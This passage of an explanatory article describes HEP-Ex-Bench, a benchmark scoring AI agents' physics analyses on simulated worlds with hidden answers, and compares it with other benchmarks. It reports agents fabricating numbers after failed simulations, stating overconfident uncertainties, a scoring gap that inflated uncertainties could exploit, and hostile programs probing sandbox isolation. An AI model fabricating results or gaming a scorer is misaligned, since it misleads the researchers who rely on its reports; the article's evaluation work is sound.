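Suppose a program always reports a mass that is too high by half its stated uncertainty. This bias is smaller than the typical random error, so nobody could detect it from a single real data set. It adds only 0.125 to the average penalty, the same amount as random errors about 12% larger than stated. Unlike those errors, the bias would not average out when physicists combined many measurements.

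HEP-Ex-Bench therefore adds a term for errors that all the worlds share:

(Z² − 1) / (2N).

To get Z, the evaluators average the errors from all N worlds, giving more weight to the more precise results, and divide by the average's uncertainty. That uncertainty shrinks with the square root of N, but a bias shared by all the worlds stays the same size. In 40 worlds, a shared bias of half a σ gives a Z of about 0.5 × √40, or 3.2.

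For this program, the extra term is another 0.125, which doubles the penalty and lowers the score from about 78% to about 61%. For the program with slightly too much random error, the extra term is only about 0.003. Comparing the results of several AI analysts with the hidden values reveals a bias they all share, which comparing the analysts with each other would not.

### Testing the test

To test the scoring, Novák and colleagues submitted deliberately flawed analyses, most of them the expert reference with one thing changed. These are the scores those analyses received on the Higgs mass task:

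| Deliberate flaw | Score relative to the reference |
|---|---|
| Stated uncertainties three times too large | 88% |
| Part of the data ignored | 76% |
| Stated uncertainties too small | 34% |
| No calibration of electrons and muons | 4% |
| Crashes in more than half of the worlds | 1% |
| Reports a remembered value, or a constant | Below 1% |

By the formula, tripling the uncertainties should reduce the score to about 27%. The 88% is probably so high because the evaluators refit the submitted model themselves and use the mass and uncertainty from that fit, so changing only the numbers in the report has less effect. An agent that inflated its reported uncertainties would therefore lose little of its score on this task, although its report would describe the measurement poorly.

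The group also wrote ten hostile programs to test the isolation of the sealed worlds. The programs tried, among other things, to read the hidden values, connect to the internet and use up all the memory.

### How the agents did

The test covered eleven models from four families. Each model ran every task nine times, three times with each of three prompts, for a total of 99 sessions per task. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the highest overall score, at 60% of the expert reference, with an uncertainty of 8 percentage points. OpenAI's GPT 6 Astra scored 38% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 31%. No open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download and run, scored above 10%.

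Claude Opus 5.5 produced the best single session on the Higgs mass, GPT 6.1 Sol on the Higgs width, and Gemini 4 Argon on both calibrations. Six sessions, all by Gemini 4 Argon, beat the expert reference on jet calibration, but no session matched it on the other three tasks.

Those six results are less impressive than they sound. The agents' corrections to the jet energy scale were about as close to the truth as the reference's, but their stated uncertainties were about half as large, and the formula rewards smaller uncertainties. The reference's uncertainties were larger because its designers had allowed for differences between simulated and real jets. The sealed worlds contained no such differences, so the allowance did not help. On real data, the agents' uncertainties might have been too small.

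Elsewhere, the agents' uncertainties were often too small. Many sessions stated uncertainties no larger than the expert's, but their results were further from the truth than those uncertainties allowed. Uncertainties that were too large were much rarer. A reader who saw only the reports might have preferred some of these analyses to the expert's, because they couldn't tell from a small error bar that it was wrong.

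On the Higgs mass task, sessions with low scores often also failed the goodness-of-fit test, which checks whether the fitted model describes the data. Failing this test is a useful warning sign because physicists can run it on real data, where they do not know the true mass.

Claude Opus 5.5 worked on the Higgs mass three times with the same prompt and settings, and its scores ranged from 8% to 89%. Letting the model reason for longer than the default did not clearly help. The average score was 36% at the default setting, 49% at a higher one and 38% at the maximum. Sessions at the maximum cost an average of $69, twice as much as at the default. With only three sessions at each setting and such a wide range of scores, the differences between settings could easily be due to chance.

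More guidance did not help either. The shortest prompt only stated the task, the middle one added background on the physics, and the longest also gave an expert's eight-step plan, from selecting events to checking the model. Averaged over the five leading models, the longest prompt did no better than the middle one on any task, and the shortest did best on the Higgs mass. Variation between sessions could have hidden a modest benefit. Novák and colleagues have not yet tested fuller systems, such as Just Furnish Context, that use teams of reviewing agents.

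Better tools may help more than better instructions. In *HEPTABench*, Menzo, Roman and colleagues (2026) had four AI systems calculate how well a detector could find a hypothetical long-lived particle. All four were more accurate and more consistent from run to run when they could use ready-made physics software as well as their ordinary coding tools. In a separate set of algebra tasks, such tools raised the success rate of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, from 8% to 79%, while GPT-5.5 succeeded every time without them. *HEPTABench* compared the systems' results with fixed reference answers, so it provides less evidence about how a program would cope with a changed detector.

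### Other tests with hidden answers

The scoring of HEP-Ex-Bench most resembles that of an earlier competition for people, described in *Fair Universe Higgs Uncertainty Challenge* (Chakkappai, Bhimji and colleagues, 2025). Participants wrote programs to measure the signal strength of Higgs bosons decaying into two tau particles. In the final round, the organisers ran each program on 1,000 sets of 100 simulated experiments, with hidden signal strengths between 0.1 and 3 and unknown shifts in the detector's response. Each program had to give ranges that would contain the true value 68.3% of the time. Narrower ranges scored better, but a program lost points if its ranges contained the true value too often or too seldom.

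The two entries that shared first prize gave ranges that contained the true value 66.8% and 67.0% of the time, according to *Higgs Signal Strength Estimation with Machine Learning under Systematic Uncertainties* (2025). So programs can state accurate uncertainties in this kind of test. But the participants started from a prepared table of 28 quantities per event and only had to do the statistical analysis. An agent in HEP-Ex-Bench also has to select the events, calibrate the detector and estimate the background.

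Several other benchmarks from 2026 test more of an agent's work but do not score its uncertainties. In *Collider-Bench*, Faroughy, Pang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to rebuild parts of four published CMS searches and predict how many signal events each would find. No agent reliably matched a physicist working with an AI assistant. Because some of the correct numbers were in public papers, the group had a language model check 364 runs for cheating, and it judged 6% to be fabricated. Most of those came from smaller models, which, for example, entered made-up numbers after their simulations failed. A program with made-up numbers written into it would do badly on sealed worlds even if nobody noticed them, because the correct numbers change from world to world.

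*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) changed the laws of physics as well as the numbers. AI agents experimented on particles in 22 simulated worlds, where gravity might fade unusually fast or invisible particles might pull on the visible ones. To pass, an agent had to predict the motion of new particles and explain the law behind it. The best of eleven models, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 26% of the worlds on a single attempt and half of them within five attempts. GPT-5.5 made the most accurate predictions but passed fewer worlds, because it tended to settle on a formula early and adjust its numbers instead of reconsidering the idea behind it. A language model graded the explanations, so these scores depend on its judgement, unlike those of HEP-Ex-Bench.

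Agents do much better on problems that need no measurement. *TheoPhysEval* (Raju, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, each of which would take a leading expert up to about a day. GPT-6 Astra solved 98% of them, for less than $3 each on average. The same model scored 38% on HEP-Ex-Bench, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the first counts correct answers and the second measures precision against an expert. Still, a theory problem supplies everything the solver needs, whereas an analyst has to work out from the data how the detector is misbehaving and how far to trust the result.

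### Why people cannot take the same test

Cosmologists have tried something similar with human analysts. In *Blinded challenge for precision cosmology with large-scale structure* (Nishimichi, D'Amico and colleagues, 2020), a team in Japan simulated the distribution of galaxies in a universe whose expansion rate, matter density and degree of clumping were kept hidden. Two teams in the United States analysed the simulated data separately. Everyone agreed beforehand to publish the results whatever they were and to change nothing after unblinding.

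The simulation covered about a hundred times the volume of the real survey it imitated, which made chance errors about ten times smaller and any flaw in the method easier to see. Both teams recovered all three values to within statistical errors of less than 1%. The paper omits the true values so that other cosmologists can still take the test.

But this test used one universe with one set of answers, and the toy study by Novák and colleagues shows how little can be learned from a single universe about an analyst who expects the right value. The hidden values in this test came from ranges four times as wide as the uncertainties of the best existing measurements, so a remembered value was less likely to be right. To repeat the test with 40 universes, the teams would have had to make their choices again each time without letting what they had already learned influence them.

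Once an analysis exists entirely as a program, anyone can rerun it, whether a person or an agent wrote it. The Fair Universe participants and the CMS-style expert references show that people's programs can also be tested on data whose answer is hidden. In a large collaboration, though, physicists make many decisions by looking at plots and discussing them over months or years, and those decisions are hard to rerun.

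Researchers can rerun an AI analyst as well as the program it writes. By comparing the 99 sessions on a task, each begun with no memory of the others, Novák and colleagues learned that the same model could produce both an excellent analysis and a nearly useless one.

### What the sealed worlds do not test

All the worlds come from the simulation of one experiment, CMS. They vary the detector and the signal but not the physics model, except for a theoretical correction in some of the Higgs width worlds. If the simulation describes jets or background processes wrongly, every sealed world has the same fault, and a program that relies on the simulation will still score well. A similar fault is one possible explanation of the disputed W boson mass. Novák and colleagues propose making future worlds with other simulation programs.

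Experts also have to build each task by deciding what should vary and by how much, writing the reference analysis, and choosing how much each kind of fault should count. A collaboration with a new kind of measurement would need to do this before testing its agents. It would also have to limit how often an agent's developers could see the scores, or they could gradually tune the agent to the sealed worlds, as Kaggle competitors do with test data. It could make such tuning harder by drawing new hidden values.

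A frozen program also cannot investigate an unexpected result. LIGO's physicists learned about the aeroplane by examining an event that had passed their cuts, and OPERA's physicists found the loose cable because they did not believe their result. HEP-Ex-Bench runs the program without the agent, so it cannot test whether an agent would look for such a fault, or stop looking once the answer matched what it expected.
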